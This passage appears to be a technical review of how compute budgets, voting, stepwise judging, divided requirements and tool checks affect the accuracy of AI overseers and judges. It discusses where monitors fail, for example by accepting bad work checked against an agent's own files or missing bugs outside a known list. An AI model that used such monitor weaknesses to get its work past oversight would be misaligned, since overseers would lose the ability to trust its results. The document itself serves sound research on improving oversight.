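Long traces are wrong more often than short ones in most published data. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (*How Much Thinking is Enough?*, 2026) ran four reasoning models three times on each of 150 competition mathematics problems and divided each model's 450 traces into ten equal groups by length. R1-Distill-7B is a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

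| Length, shortest to longest tenth | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-7B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 84% | 84% | 93% |
| 2 | 91% | 84% | 71% | 100% |
| 3 | 93% | 80% | 91% | 89% |
| 4 | 93% | 93% | 84% | 78% |
| 5 | 84% | 80% | 87% | 76% |
| 6 | 84% | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| 7 | 84% | 76% | 73% | 71% |
| 8 | 80% | 67% | 76% | 76% |
| 9 | 62% | 67% | 51% | 69% |
| 10 | 44% | 73% | 24% | 84% |

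Each cell has 45 traces, so differences of ten points could easily be due to chance. The collapse of DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-7B in the longest tenths is much too large to be chance. QwQ and Qwen3 do not collapse, and their longest traces do better than their next-longest.

It would be a mistake to read the table as the effect of thinking longer, because hard problems both draw long traces and produce more errors. The following numbers are invented, but they show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that extra thinking helps on every problem:

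| | After 1,000 tokens | After 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 90% right | 95% right |
| Hard problem | 30% right | 45% right |

If a model spends 1,000 tokens on each of 90 easy problems and 10 hard ones, and 4,000 tokens on each of another 10 easy problems and 90 hard ones, its short traces would be right 84% of the time and its long traces 50%. A plot of accuracy against trace length would make longer thinking look harmful because most of the long traces are on hard problems.

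The conditions for this are present in the real data. Zhai and colleagues measured how many steps of its own trace a model needed before it could give the right answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the average rose from 1.6 steps on the easiest level of problems to 19 on the hardest. In Wang's regression for the visual puzzles, the models' traces are about 70% shorter on a puzzle that every model solves than on one that none solves, a much larger gap than the 21% difference between successes and failures on the same puzzle.

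Attempts at the same problem can differ in difficulty too. A model that starts with a good approach reaches the answer quickly, while one that makes an early mistake may spend thousands of tokens trying to recover. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case with Nemotron-4B, a small model from Nvidia. On hard problems, its answers were right 88% of the time when it used fewer than 2,000 tokens and 0.6% when it used 10,000 to 25,000. An early mistake may cause both the long trace and the wrong answer, so cutting the trace short would save money but wouldn't necessarily make the answer right.

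Wang proposes the experiment that would separate these explanations: assign token budgets at random, draw repeated answers from the same model to the same item, and estimate

p(correct | do(B = b), model, item),

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the budget B to b and doesn't merely observe it. This is the counterpart of the response-signal experiments that psychologists use on people.

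### What happens when researchers force the length

Several experiments come close to Wang's design by setting the length of the trace, for example by capping it. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 grade-school arithmetic problems, capped its reasoning at limits from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and then made it answer. Without a cap, the model used 1,388 tokens on average. Capping cut its output by nearly half without a substantial loss of accuracy, so on easy problems accuracy levels off well before the model would stop on its own.

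On some tasks, capping the length of a model's reasoning improves its accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what people in a story believe. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with a cap of 1,000 tokens on one benchmark, and the 32-billion version did best with 2,000 on that benchmark and 1,000 on another. On the easier benchmark, managing the reasoning length consistently gave better results than leaving it unrestricted. Choosing the best of several caps after seeing the scores exaggerates the benefit, but a consistent gain is hard to reconcile with the prediction that more time never lowers expected accuracy.

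Researchers can also make a model keep reasoning past the point where it would stop, by replacing its end-of-thinking marker with the word "Wait". Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Long, but Short*, did this repeatedly with two small models on five reasoning tasks. Accuracy first rose with the number of extra rounds, then fell. They cite earlier work with the same pattern, in which two, four or six extra rounds helped, but further rounds sent the model into repetitive loops.

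This shows that added length can cause errors. Confounding with difficulty can't explain the result, because every problem got the same treatment. But something other than the added computation may be causing the errors. The word "Wait" hints that something is wrong with the answer. The old text also stays in view, and Metel and colleagues suspected that it was confusing the models, so they let the model attend only to the question, its first attempt and the shortest revision so far. With that change, accuracy stayed stable over a wide range of extra rounds and exceeded the ordinary method's best result. Much of the harm seems to come from keeping earlier attempts in view. The diffusion model has no counterpart to this, because it summarizes the past in a single number.

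Raising a model's effort setting is a gentler intervention, and the one most users of an overseer would make. According to Wang, a reply to de Varda and colleagues found that this changed accuracy little in five of six tasks.

### Reaching the right answer and leaving it

A model can reach the right answer and then switch to a wrong one. Lee and colleagues call this answer drift, which is unrelated to the drift rate of the diffusion model. They identify each point in a trace where the model commits to an answer. A trace shows answer drift if an earlier answer is right and the last is wrong.

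A model can also fail because it keeps reasoning after it has found the answer. Lee and colleagues describe a competition problem on which Nemotron-4B reached the correct answer, 279, checked it, reached it again, started another approach, and ran out of tokens without giving a final answer.

Zhai and colleagues measured the same surplus in traces that ended in a correct answer. They cut each trace after its first step, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer each time. Between 61% and 93% of the steps, depending on the model and benchmark, came after the first point at which the forced answer was right. When a different model answered from the partial traces, the range was 31% to 60%. An early correct answer can be a lucky guess, or the model may have been able to answer without any reasoning, so not all of the surplus is waste. Because the measurement covers only correct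 traces, it leaves out those in which the extra steps led the model from a right answer to a wrong one.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the surplus to training. They prove that if a model is rewarded for correct answers and not penalized for length, no policy with a finite average stopping time is optimal. People in experiments, by contrast, have a reason to set a threshold because they want to go home. However, the proof assumes that further steps can add progress but never undo it, which answer drift violates.

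Answer drift, in which a language model abandons the right answer as it reasons, is by itself consistent with the diffusion model, because the balance of evidence can also cross zero in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, where every item has a drift of 0.5 and the noise is 1, about 6% of items go from the right verdict to the wrong one between 1 and 4 units of time, but 21% go from wrong to right, so accuracy still rises. A collection of only the traces that abandoned the right answer would look like strong evidence against the diffusion model, but it would leave out the 21% that moved to the right answer.

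Moves toward and away from a correct answer have to be counted together, and training can change the balance between them. Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B to favour stretches of reasoning that led to a correct intermediate answer and to avoid those that led away from one. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 59.4%, compared with 58.1% for a strong standard training method, with practically no difference in length. The model also abandoned its approach 41% less often. The gain is small, and accuracy on one benchmark fell, but the result suggests that how a model uses its tokens matters separately from how many it uses.

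### Re-reading evidence and sampling it again

In the diffusion model, every moment brings a new sample of evidence. An overseer reviewing a pull request has all the evidence from the start, and a longer trace adds computation on that fixed text, so rereading a suspicious line doesn't provide more evidence against it. In the letter task, one accurate count settles the answer, and a second is useful only because the first may contain a mistake. The noise is therefore in the processing, and it need not average out within a single trace, because each new pass can draw on the previous one's conclusions, including its mistakes.

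An overseer does get new evidence when it runs a test or opens another file. Without such tools, separate verdicts are closer to fresh samples than further reasoning is, because each verdict starts again from the item and an error in one can't spread to the others. The diffusion formula therefore describes an average over many verdicts more naturally than it describes a single trace as it gets longer. For a single trace, the formula still suggests that accuracy rises and then levels off, but it doesn't guarantee that accuracy will stay at its peak.

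How much of this applies to overseers is uncertain, because only some of the tasks resembled judging. The letter and button tasks did, since they asked for a choice between fixed alternatives. The mathematics, visual puzzles and story questions tested solving, as did all the experiments that forced the length of the reasoning. A solver that abandons a wrong answer often switches to another wrong one, whereas an overseer with two possible verdicts can only switch from a wrong verdict to the right one. Changes of mind should therefore harm accuracy less in judging than in solving, unless they mostly run in one direction. An overseer told to keep looking for problems might well flag more and more sound work, which would show up as a rising false rejection rate.

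## Measuring the curve: longer reasoning, repeated judgments and divided work

Researchers measure an overseer's accuracy curve with a compute sweep, an experiment in which the overseer judges the same items at several compute budgets. The extra compute can be used for a longer chain of reasoning, more verdicts on each item, narrower questions, or tools that test the work directly. Published experiments show gains from all four, but the gains vary widely with the overseer and the task.

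### Running a compute sweep

The experimenter starts with a fixed set of items whose correct verdicts people or tests have already established. With the same items at every budget, a change in accuracy can't come from a change in difficulty. The set needs plenty of both good and bad items for reliable estimates of both error rates.

A few hundred items often aren't enough to show which overseer is more accurate. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had several models grade olympiad proofs as pass or fail and compared their grades with those of human experts. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts more often than another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (87.5% to 86.0%), but on the full set of 1,000, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed more often (87.3% to 84.2%). GPT-OSS-120B's agreement on the 200 proofs also ranged from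 83% to 88% over four runs, so a sweep needs several runs at each budget. The 200 proofs came from only 30 problems, which makes them less informative than 200 unrelated ones, so Grayzel checked the comparisons by resampling whole problems instead of single proofs.

Next, the experimenter sets the budget, because the lengths an overseer chooses for itself are misleading even within one item. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that among traces for the same question, the shorter ones were generally more accurate. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) shows how to control length fully. Its experiments on problem-solving covered budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500, using "Wait" to prolong the reasoning and a cap to end it. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Counting changes in both directions is also useful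 for an overseer.

Very small token budgets can distort the measured curve. *SLMJury* (2026) ran judges with limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens. At the lower limit, models that always reason before answering used all ten tokens on reasoning and never gave a verdict. Counting those missing verdicts as rejections would make the false rejection rate very high at the lower limit and much lower at the higher one, even though the overseer's judgment hadn't changed. Missing verdicts should be reported in a separate column.

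Small budgets can also reverse the ranking of two methods. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) tested a small OpenAI model on financial questions at 14 token budgets. With 1,000 tokens, a single call answered 18% correctly, while a system that planned, searched and verified scored near zero because planning left too few tokens for an answer. From 1,500 tokens up, that system did better than the single call, reaching about 44% against 40%.

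At each budget, the experimenter records the false acceptance rate, the false rejection rate and the cost. Cost needs a single currency. Nolasque and colleagues convert everything to "output-equivalent" tokens, and Buvanesh and colleagues use dollars, with separate prices for what a model reads and what it writes. For an overseer that makes m calls per item, the cost in dollars is

cost = m × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

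A cost estimate that leaves out input tokens can miss most of the cost. Suppose an overseer must check 40 requirements against 30,000 tokens of code and writes 4,000 tokens in total, however the work is divided. At invented prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, one call costs $0.15. Forty calls that check one requirement each cost $3.66, because the overseer reads the code forty times. Four calls that check ten requirements each cost $0.42. Counting only reasoning tokens would show no difference between these three options.

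Finally, the experimenter repeats the sweep for each overseen model. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a verifier's ability to recognize correct answers depends mainly on how hard the problem is, while its ability to catch wrong answers depends mainly on which model wrote them. Stronger models' errors are harder to spot, so a false acceptance rate measured on a weak model's mistakes is likely to be too low for a strong model.

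### Fitting a curve and testing it

People usually fit a curve to a sweep to predict results at a budget nobody has tried. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which is about how models improve with training compute, argues that a close fit to the data behind the curve is the wrong test for this purpose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends holding out some budgets and checking the fitted curve against them. In a compute sweep, the held-out budgets should be the highest ones.

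A change of axes makes the diffusion model's curve easy to check. Squaring and inverting the formula for d′ gives

1/d′² = 1/d′max² + (s²/(η²·d′max²)) × (1/t).

A plot of 1/d′² against 1/t should therefore be a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/d′max², which gives the ceiling. If the points follow a curve instead, the model doesn't describe this overseer.

The ceiling is the least reliable part of the fit. In the earlier example with v = 0.5, η = 0.5 and s = 1, the overseer's d′ is 0.89 after 1 unit of time and 1.15 after 2, and its true ceiling is 2. With 1,000 good and 1,000 bad items, the standard error of d′ at 2 units is about 0.06. Even if d′ at 1 unit were measured exactly, an error of that size at 2 units would put the estimated ceiling at 1.5 or 3.1. Measurements at 4 and 16 units with a similar error would put it between 1.9 and 2.1.

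*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found the same problem in real data on training small models. Independent estimates of the curve agreed well near the data but varied widely on how much error would remain with unlimited scale. The paper concludes that estimates of this remaining error aren't reliable until the curve begins to flatten. A sweep that stops while accuracy is still climbing can therefore support only a modest extrapolation.

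### Longer reasoning

In a study published by OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues varied the token budget of the company's deployed code reviewer, then based on GPT-5.1-Codex, and measured its recall, the share of known bugs it found. The known bugs were ones that an earlier reviewer model had flagged and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs even with a small fraction of the tokens the coding model had used to write the code. A larger budget mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms.

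Trębacz and colleagues suggest that a small budget is so effective because showing that a change is wrong often takes only a few targeted guesses and checks, while writing a correct one can require a broad search.

The list of known bugs limits what the sweep can measure. If a reviewer with more time finds a real bug that isn't on the list, the test can't count it, and only a person who examines the comment can tell whether it is right. To see how far this can distort the results, suppose the code contains 50 known bugs and 30 that nobody has found yet.

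| | Quick review | Long review |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found | 40 | 45 |
| New bugs found | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 15 | 10 |
| Recall on known bugs | 80% | 90% |
| Recall on all bugs | 56% | 81% |
| Share of comments that match a known bug | 67% | 60% |
| Share of comments that are right | 75% | 87% |

Recall on known bugs rises by 10 points when recall on all bugs rises by 25. If the experimenter counts every comment that matches no known bug as a false alarm, the long review also looks less precise than the quick one. A reviewer model found the bugs on the list, so the list favours bugs that such models tend to find. This may partly explain high recall at a small budget.

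The reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in code written by OpenAI's Codex, and its recall fell faster on the Codex code as the budget shrank. In deployment, authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues think model-written code may be harder to check, though the two sets of bugs may differ in other ways. Either way, a budget chosen by testing on human-written code could be too small for model-written code.

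Longer reasoning doesn't help every overseer. Grayzel ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 200 proofs at default and high effort. The model agreed with the experts on 84% of them both times, but the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Raising the effort did make a large difference for GPT-OSS-120B. The judges had a correct proof to compare against, which probably made the task easier and may explain why Gemini's default effort was enough.

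The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the prompt. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges of AI-written clinical notes, which can omit things they should contain. With one prompt, the judge's score on 151 pairs rose from 0.546 without reasoning to 0.669 at high effort. With a carefully engineered prompt, the judge scored 0.635 without reasoning, and reasoning added only 0.013, which could easily be chance. Good instructions and extra reasoning seem to partly substitute for each other here, so testing different levels of reasoning with a poor prompt would exaggerate the value of compute.

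### Judging each step and taking votes

An overseer can judge the same item several times, or judge one part of it at a time, instead of reasoning for longer in one call. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared these two methods on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 math solutions written by 12 models. The overseer must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score combines precision (how many of the errors it reports are real) with recall (how many of the real errors it reports).

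With one pass, the overseer reads the whole solution and names the first wrong step. With eight votes, it does this eight times and the most common answer is used. With stepwise judging, it makes a separate call for each step and sees the solution only up to that step. The solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so eight votes and stepwise judging take about the same number of calls. The last column shows the two methods combined, with eight votes on every step.

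| Overseer | One pass | Eight votes | Each step | Each step, eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| Approximate calls per solution | 1 | 8 | 8 | 60 |

QwQ-32B-Preview gains more than 20 points from voting alone, so many of its errors varied from call to call (a large η_call in the diffusion model). R1-Distill-32B gains only 2.3 points, so most of its errors probably recur on the same solutions. R1-Distill-32B is 25 points ahead with one pass, which is a good reason to prefer it, but that lead almost disappears with about 60 calls.

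Kim and colleagues conclude that performance rises monotonically as the overseer generates more reasoning tokens, and they repeat the claim in the abstract of the published version, *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2026). The averages support it, but on grade-school problems, the easiest of the four sets, R1-Distill-32B's score fell from 83.9 with one pass to 82.2 with eight votes and 80.3 when it judged each step.

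Stepwise judging is also stricter, which could account for some of that fall. In a separate test where the overseer rated whole answers, a high stepwise score was better evidence that the answer was right, but more of the right answers got low scores. Kim and colleagues examined 90 right answers that the smaller R1 distillation had rejected at some step. In 44% of them, the first rejected step really was wrong, so the solution had reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Such a rejection is a mistake if only the answer matters, as it might when grading a student, but not if an engineer wants to reuse the argument and needs its steps to be right.

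The two kinds of judgment worked best together. When the larger R1 distillation chose among eight candidate answers, it was right 51.1% of the time by judging whole answers, 50.3% by judging steps, and 52.0% by averaging the two scores. Picking at random would have been right about 38% of the time.

None of these conditions made a single chain of reasoning longer. A fair comparison would keep the total number of thinking tokens fixed and vary how they are divided between calls. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) does this for problem-solving, comparing one call of 6,000 thinking tokens with three calls of 2,000. For judging proofs, *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that repeated checks are more efficient than a longer chain of thought.

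That paper's rule is to reject a proof as soon as any check finds an error, rather than take a majority vote. If one check has a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 5%, four independent checks under this rule would accept 0.8% of bad proofs and reject 18.5% of good ones. That would raise d′ from 2.2 to 3.3. Checks by the same model are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but the rule would still be biased towards rejection.

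Grayzel's results let us separate the effect of the voting rule from the effect of voting itself. Three cheap models graded all 1,000 proofs, and Grayzel combined their verdicts in two ways. The published precision and recall give the following error rates.

| Rule for passing a proof | False acceptance | False rejection | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three pass it | 16% | 9% | 2.3 |
| All three pass it | 7% | 22% | 2.3 |

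The stricter rule cuts false acceptances by more than half but hardly changes d′. Both rules use the same three verdicts, so switching between them takes no extra compute. An experimenter who wants fewer false acceptances should try a stricter rule before using more compute. Requiring unanimity also reduced the variation in agreement between runs to about 1 point, compared with 2 for a single model.

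### Finer scores, repeats and separate criteria

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines three other ways to make an overseer more accurate. The overseer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored agents' attempts at tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The paper measures pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a successful attempt gets a higher score than a failed attempt at the same task.

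The cheapest change concerns how to read the score. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A standard judge reports the most probable score and discards the rest. Kwok and colleagues average over the whole distribution, so that a model that is 60% sure of a 4 and 40% sure of a 5 gives 4.4. They also use a scale with up to 20 levels. The full score is the average

R = (1/(C·K)) × Σ p(v)·φ(v),

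where C is the number of criteria, K is the number of repeats, p(v) is the probability of score token v, φ(v) is its numerical value, and the sum runs over all criteria, repeats and scores.

| Change | Pairwise accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 20 score levels | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 to 16 repeats | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Averaging helps mostly by breaking ties. On a single pass, the standard judge gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of pairs, and sixteen repeats reduced this to 5.5%. A score averaged over the judge's probabilities for each possible score never tied, and one pass with it did as well as sixteen with the standard judge. This saves a good deal of money wherever the provider reveals those probabilities.

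But a tie can be useful. Kwok and colleagues ran one difficult pair 100 times. The standard judge tied 88 times and chose the right attempt the other 12 times. The averaged score with 20 levels chose the right attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. For someone who must pick an attempt at once, the averaged score is clearly better, since settling the standard judge's ties by coin flip would give 56 right choices on average. An overseer that can send uncertain cases to a more intensive check might prefer the standard judge, because its ties show which cases to send.

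Repeats improved accuracy only modestly for the compute they used. If scores for good and bad attempts follow normal curves with equal spread, pairwise accuracy is Φ(d′/√2), so sixteen repeats raised d′ from about 0.94 to 1.07. If all the error had been independent noise, they would have quadrupled d′. Fitting the straight-line formula for d′ to these two values, with the number of repeats in place of t, gives a ceiling of about 77.7% pairwise accuracy, only 0.2 points above the result with sixteen repeats. Two values can't test the formula, and the sample was small (200 attempts), but sixteen repeats seem to have given nearly all the available benefit. Kwok and colleagues likewise explain that averaging reduces the variance of the score but leaves its bias unchanged.

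Judging an attempt on separate criteria can reduce errors that remain when a judge answers the same question repeatedly. A judge with one broad question can fix on whatever is most noticeable and overlook the rest. The three criteria were whether the attempt met every requirement, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs showed signs of failure.

Pairwise accuracy is limited as a measure for oversight because it covers only how well an overseer ranks attempts. An overseer that must allow or block a single action has nothing to rank it against, so it needs a threshold that someone has chosen and tested.

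### Dividing the requirements

Some overseers must give many verdicts on one piece of work, for example when a contract has to meet twenty conditions. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) compares asking for all the verdicts in one call with dividing them among several calls, which it terms sharding. Each of these calls still includes the whole work but asks for fewer verdicts.

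They compared a single call that gave all the verdicts on an ordinary budget, a single call that gave them all on a larger budget with an instruction to go step by step, and several calls that gave a few verdicts each. They aimed to give the larger single call and the divided calls the same total budget, so that only the number of verdicts per call differed. They measured agreement with human experts using kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

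| Task and overseer | Requirements | One call | One call, larger budget | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replications of research papers, Claude Opus 4.8 | 116 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 |
| Legal documents, Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 or more | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
| Clinical trial reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |

On the research replications, the larger budget didn't help when a single call judged everything, while dividing the work improved agreement substantially. The advantage grew with the number of requirements. Dividing the work also made up for a weaker model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with divided work reached 0.75, compared with 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.6 judging everything in one call. Opus matched Sonnet's 0.75 when its single call had the larger budget.

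However, the budgets were less equal than the design suggests. In the replication test, the larger single call could write at most 8,000 tokens, or about 69 per requirement, while the divided version made one call per requirement, each with a limit of 1,500 tokens. The divided calls returned short verdicts, so they probably didn't use most of that limit, but a single call with a much higher limit might still have matched them.

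A test of group sizes on the same material is more convincing. With Sonnet 4.6, groups of 32 requirements reached a kappa of 0.86, against 0.70 for a single call. Covering all 116 requirements this way takes four calls, which together could write at most 6,000 tokens. Using one call per requirement was the most expensive choice, with about 23 times as many input tokens as groups of 32, but it reached a kappa of only 0.73.

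Akinwande and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. If a requirement is unmet, the probability that the overseer catches the failure is

ρ × g(b/n) × h(n),

where b is the budget of the call, n is the number of verdicts it must give, and ρ is the probability that the evidence could expose the failure at all. The function g rises with the budget per verdict. The function h stays near 1 up to some capacity and then falls as n grows. More budget raises g but can't restore h, and dividing the work restores h. In a test with artificial arithmetic problems, this product explained 91% of the variation in accuracy across combinations of budget and load.

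The model also predicts that dividing the work won't help when the overseer is below its capacity. Stronger overseers did no better on the clinical reports when the work was divided, since they could already handle 22 questions at once. An overseer that checked 64 independent code patches in one call did as well as one that checked them separately. In another test with artificial arithmetic problems, accuracy in a single call recovered completely once the overseer had more room and was told to work through the problems one at a time.

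A structured form can sometimes replace separate calls. Akinwande and colleagues used one call to fill in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for each requirement. On the legal documents, this worked as well as dividing the work. On the replications with 16 requirements, Opus 4.8 did almost as well with the table as with divided work. With 116 requirements, it scored 0.17 lower with the table than with divided work, and also did worse than with no table.

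### Running checks with tools

All the methods so far give the overseer more computation on the same text, whereas tools give it new evidence. Trębacz and colleagues found that access to the whole code base and permission to run code helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems in review and raise fewer false alarms.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built an overseer around such checks. It works in four steps:

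1. One model call lists the claims in the agent's work, and another derives the requirements from the task description alone, so that the agent can't narrow its own goal.
2. Further calls propose a check for each claim and requirement and run it, for example by executing the agent's program.
3. A separate call reviews whether each check was adequate and ran properly.
4. Ordinary software, not a language model, combines the results into a verdict that ranges from "verified" to "refuted". If a check fails to run, the work can't count as verified.

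For example, an agent had written a fast routine for finding the dominant eigenvalue of a small matrix. The routine got full marks on the benchmark, which tested correctness on only one random matrix of each size. The overseer tried 4,083 matrices and found one with very large and very small entries on which rounding error made the result wrong.

Sun and colleagues also tested how well the overseer picks a successful attempt from five. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 36 tasks had both successful and failed attempts. The overseer with tools got credit on 30 of them, while the same model got credit on 24 when it only read records of the attempts and scored them with Kwok and colleagues' method. The scoring rules probably favour the overseer with tools, because they give credit for a tie for first place if any of the tied attempts was right. Ties are more likely with its few verdict levels than with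 the continuous scores of the other method.

It also takes much longer. Checking one attempt takes tens of minutes, while producing it took about three. The reading overseer needs about five comparisons per task, each taking seconds. Sun and colleagues didn't compare the two with equal time, so the six extra tasks could partly reflect the extra time spent checking.

When the same overseer gave feedback to an agent that was still working, the agent solved more tasks on all three benchmarks: 11 of 12 mathematics problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. The agent solved 30 tasks only with feedback and 9 only without it, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. But on the mathematics and Terminal-Bench tasks, the software also sent the agent back to work if it tried to finish without a verdict, so some of the gain may come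 from those extra attempts.

The overseer with tools still got six tasks wrong. On two, it accepted bad work because it tested the result against files that the agent itself had produced. On two others, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only good attempt. On the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check. Better tools would clearly have helped only with the last two. To avoid the other mistakes, the overseer would have had to choose the right thing to check.

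### Choosing for a given task

A pilot run can narrow the choice before a full sweep. The experimenter runs the overseer about eight times on each of a few hundred labelled items at a moderate budget and examines the items it got wrong. If its verdicts on those items were split, votes or averaged scores should help, as they did for QwQ-32B-Preview. If it gave the same wrong verdict every time, more votes would repeat the mistake, and the experimenter has to change the question or the evidence.

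The missed items usually show which method is needed. If they come from long lists of requirements, and the overseer gets the same requirements right when it sees only a few, the work needs dividing. The best group size depends on the model, so it is worth trying several. If the mistake is in a late step of a long argument, judging each step is the natural choice. If the answer depends on a fact that isn't in the text, such as how a program behaves on an unusual input, the overseer needs tools.

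Whether a judge should use reasoning depends on the subject. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters as judges, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning brought the largest gains for the extra computation in mathematics and code, where a judge has to verify intermediate steps. On questions of safety and knowledge, it helped little and sometimes made the judge worse. In some of those cases, the judge had brought in irrelevant considerations. The gain shrank as the models got larger, so the pattern may be weaker in frontier models.

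Some improvements are nearly free and should come first: a better prompt, an averaged score, and a voting rule that suits the relative cost of the two errors. For a code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues express that cost as the expected value of showing a comment to a programmer. If P is the probability that the comment is right, showing it is worthwhile when

P × (cost saved) − (cost of checking it) − (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm) > 0.

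Suppose a real bug wastes 60 minutes if nobody catches it, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage to the programmer's concentration and trust. The reviewer should then show any comment with more than a 21% chance of being right. If an uncaught bug wasted only 20 minutes, the threshold would be 50%.

When methods use the same amount of compute, the choice between them can depend on how quickly a decision is needed. An overseer that has to approve an agent's next command can take votes, check steps separately or divide up the requirements, because these checks all run in parallel. Longer chains of reasoning and tool checks that take tens of minutes suit work that can wait, such as a large change to a shared code base.

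## Finding the errors that more deliberation does not remove

Averaging removes the noise in an overseer's verdicts but not the errors it repeats every time it judges the same item. Suppose two overseers each score a wrong answer above a right one 30% of the time. The first has a 30% chance of doing so on every pair of answers. The second always misranks the same 30% of pairs and never misranks the rest. Both would have about the same error rate on a test with one call per pair, but averaging many scores for each answer would remove nearly all of the first overseer's errors and none of the second's.

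### Splitting the error into bias and variance

Buvanesh and colleagues measure the two parts separately. Take one correct and one incorrect answer to the same problem, and let p be the probability that the overseer scores the incorrect one at least as high (a tie counts as an error). Then

p = p² + p(1 − p),

where p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. Averaged over all pairs, the two terms add up to the ranking error. In the example, the overseer that errs at random has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21. The consistent one has a squared bias of 0.30 and no variance.

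Buvanesh and colleagues run the whole scoring procedure 20 times at each budget and estimate p for each pair as the fraction of runs that put it in the wrong order. Squaring that estimate would overstate the squared bias, because chance variation in the count inflates the square. They therefore subtract p(1 − p)/19 from the squared bias and add it to the variance. If the overseer misranks a pair in 6 of 20 runs, the squared bias is 0.079 instead of 0.09, and the variance is 0.221 instead of 0.21.

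Averaging would also remove the squared bias of 0.09 in the overseer that errs at random, so squared bias isn't the same as permanent error. Averaging makes a misranking less likely if the correct answer has the higher average score, and more likely if the incorrect answer does. In an invented example, the correct answer's average score is one point higher than the incorrect answer's in 90% of pairs and one point lower in the other 10%, and single scores have a standard deviation of 2.

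| Scores averaged per answer | Squared bias | Variance | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The squared bias falls at first because averaging fixes most of the errors in the 90% of pairs where the correct answer has the higher average. It levels off near 0.10, the share of pairs where the incorrect answer does. An estimate from a single small budget would therefore overstate the bias that remains at larger budgets.

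### What repeated scoring removed

In the main experiments, GPT-OSS-20B and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, each wrote 128 answers to every problem in three sets (competition mathematics, puzzles and programming) and then judged their own answers. Variance kept falling as the models did more judging, while squared bias fell and then flattened. Between 10 and 20 rounds of scoring, variance dropped by 19% to 28% and squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error.

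To extrapolate beyond 20 rounds, Buvanesh and colleagues fitted the variance after M rounds with the formula a + b/√M, which matched the data closely. Averaging M scores shrinks their noise by a factor of √M, so the share of pairs that are too close to call shrinks at about the same rate. With the bias held at its 20-round value, the fit implies that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the error that remains with unlimited rounds. This range depends on the fitted formula. In principle, a pair's variance goes to zero unless its two average scores are exactly equal, so the true share may be even closer to 100%.

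These figures come from SCORPIO, a scoring method that Buvanesh and colleagues designed to get more out of each call. It shuffles the answers, divides them into groups of four, and has the model score each group in a single call, rating every answer from 1 to 10. Each round uses new random groups, and an answer's final score is its average over the rounds. A round over 128 answers takes 32 calls, compared with 128 for scoring each answer alone.

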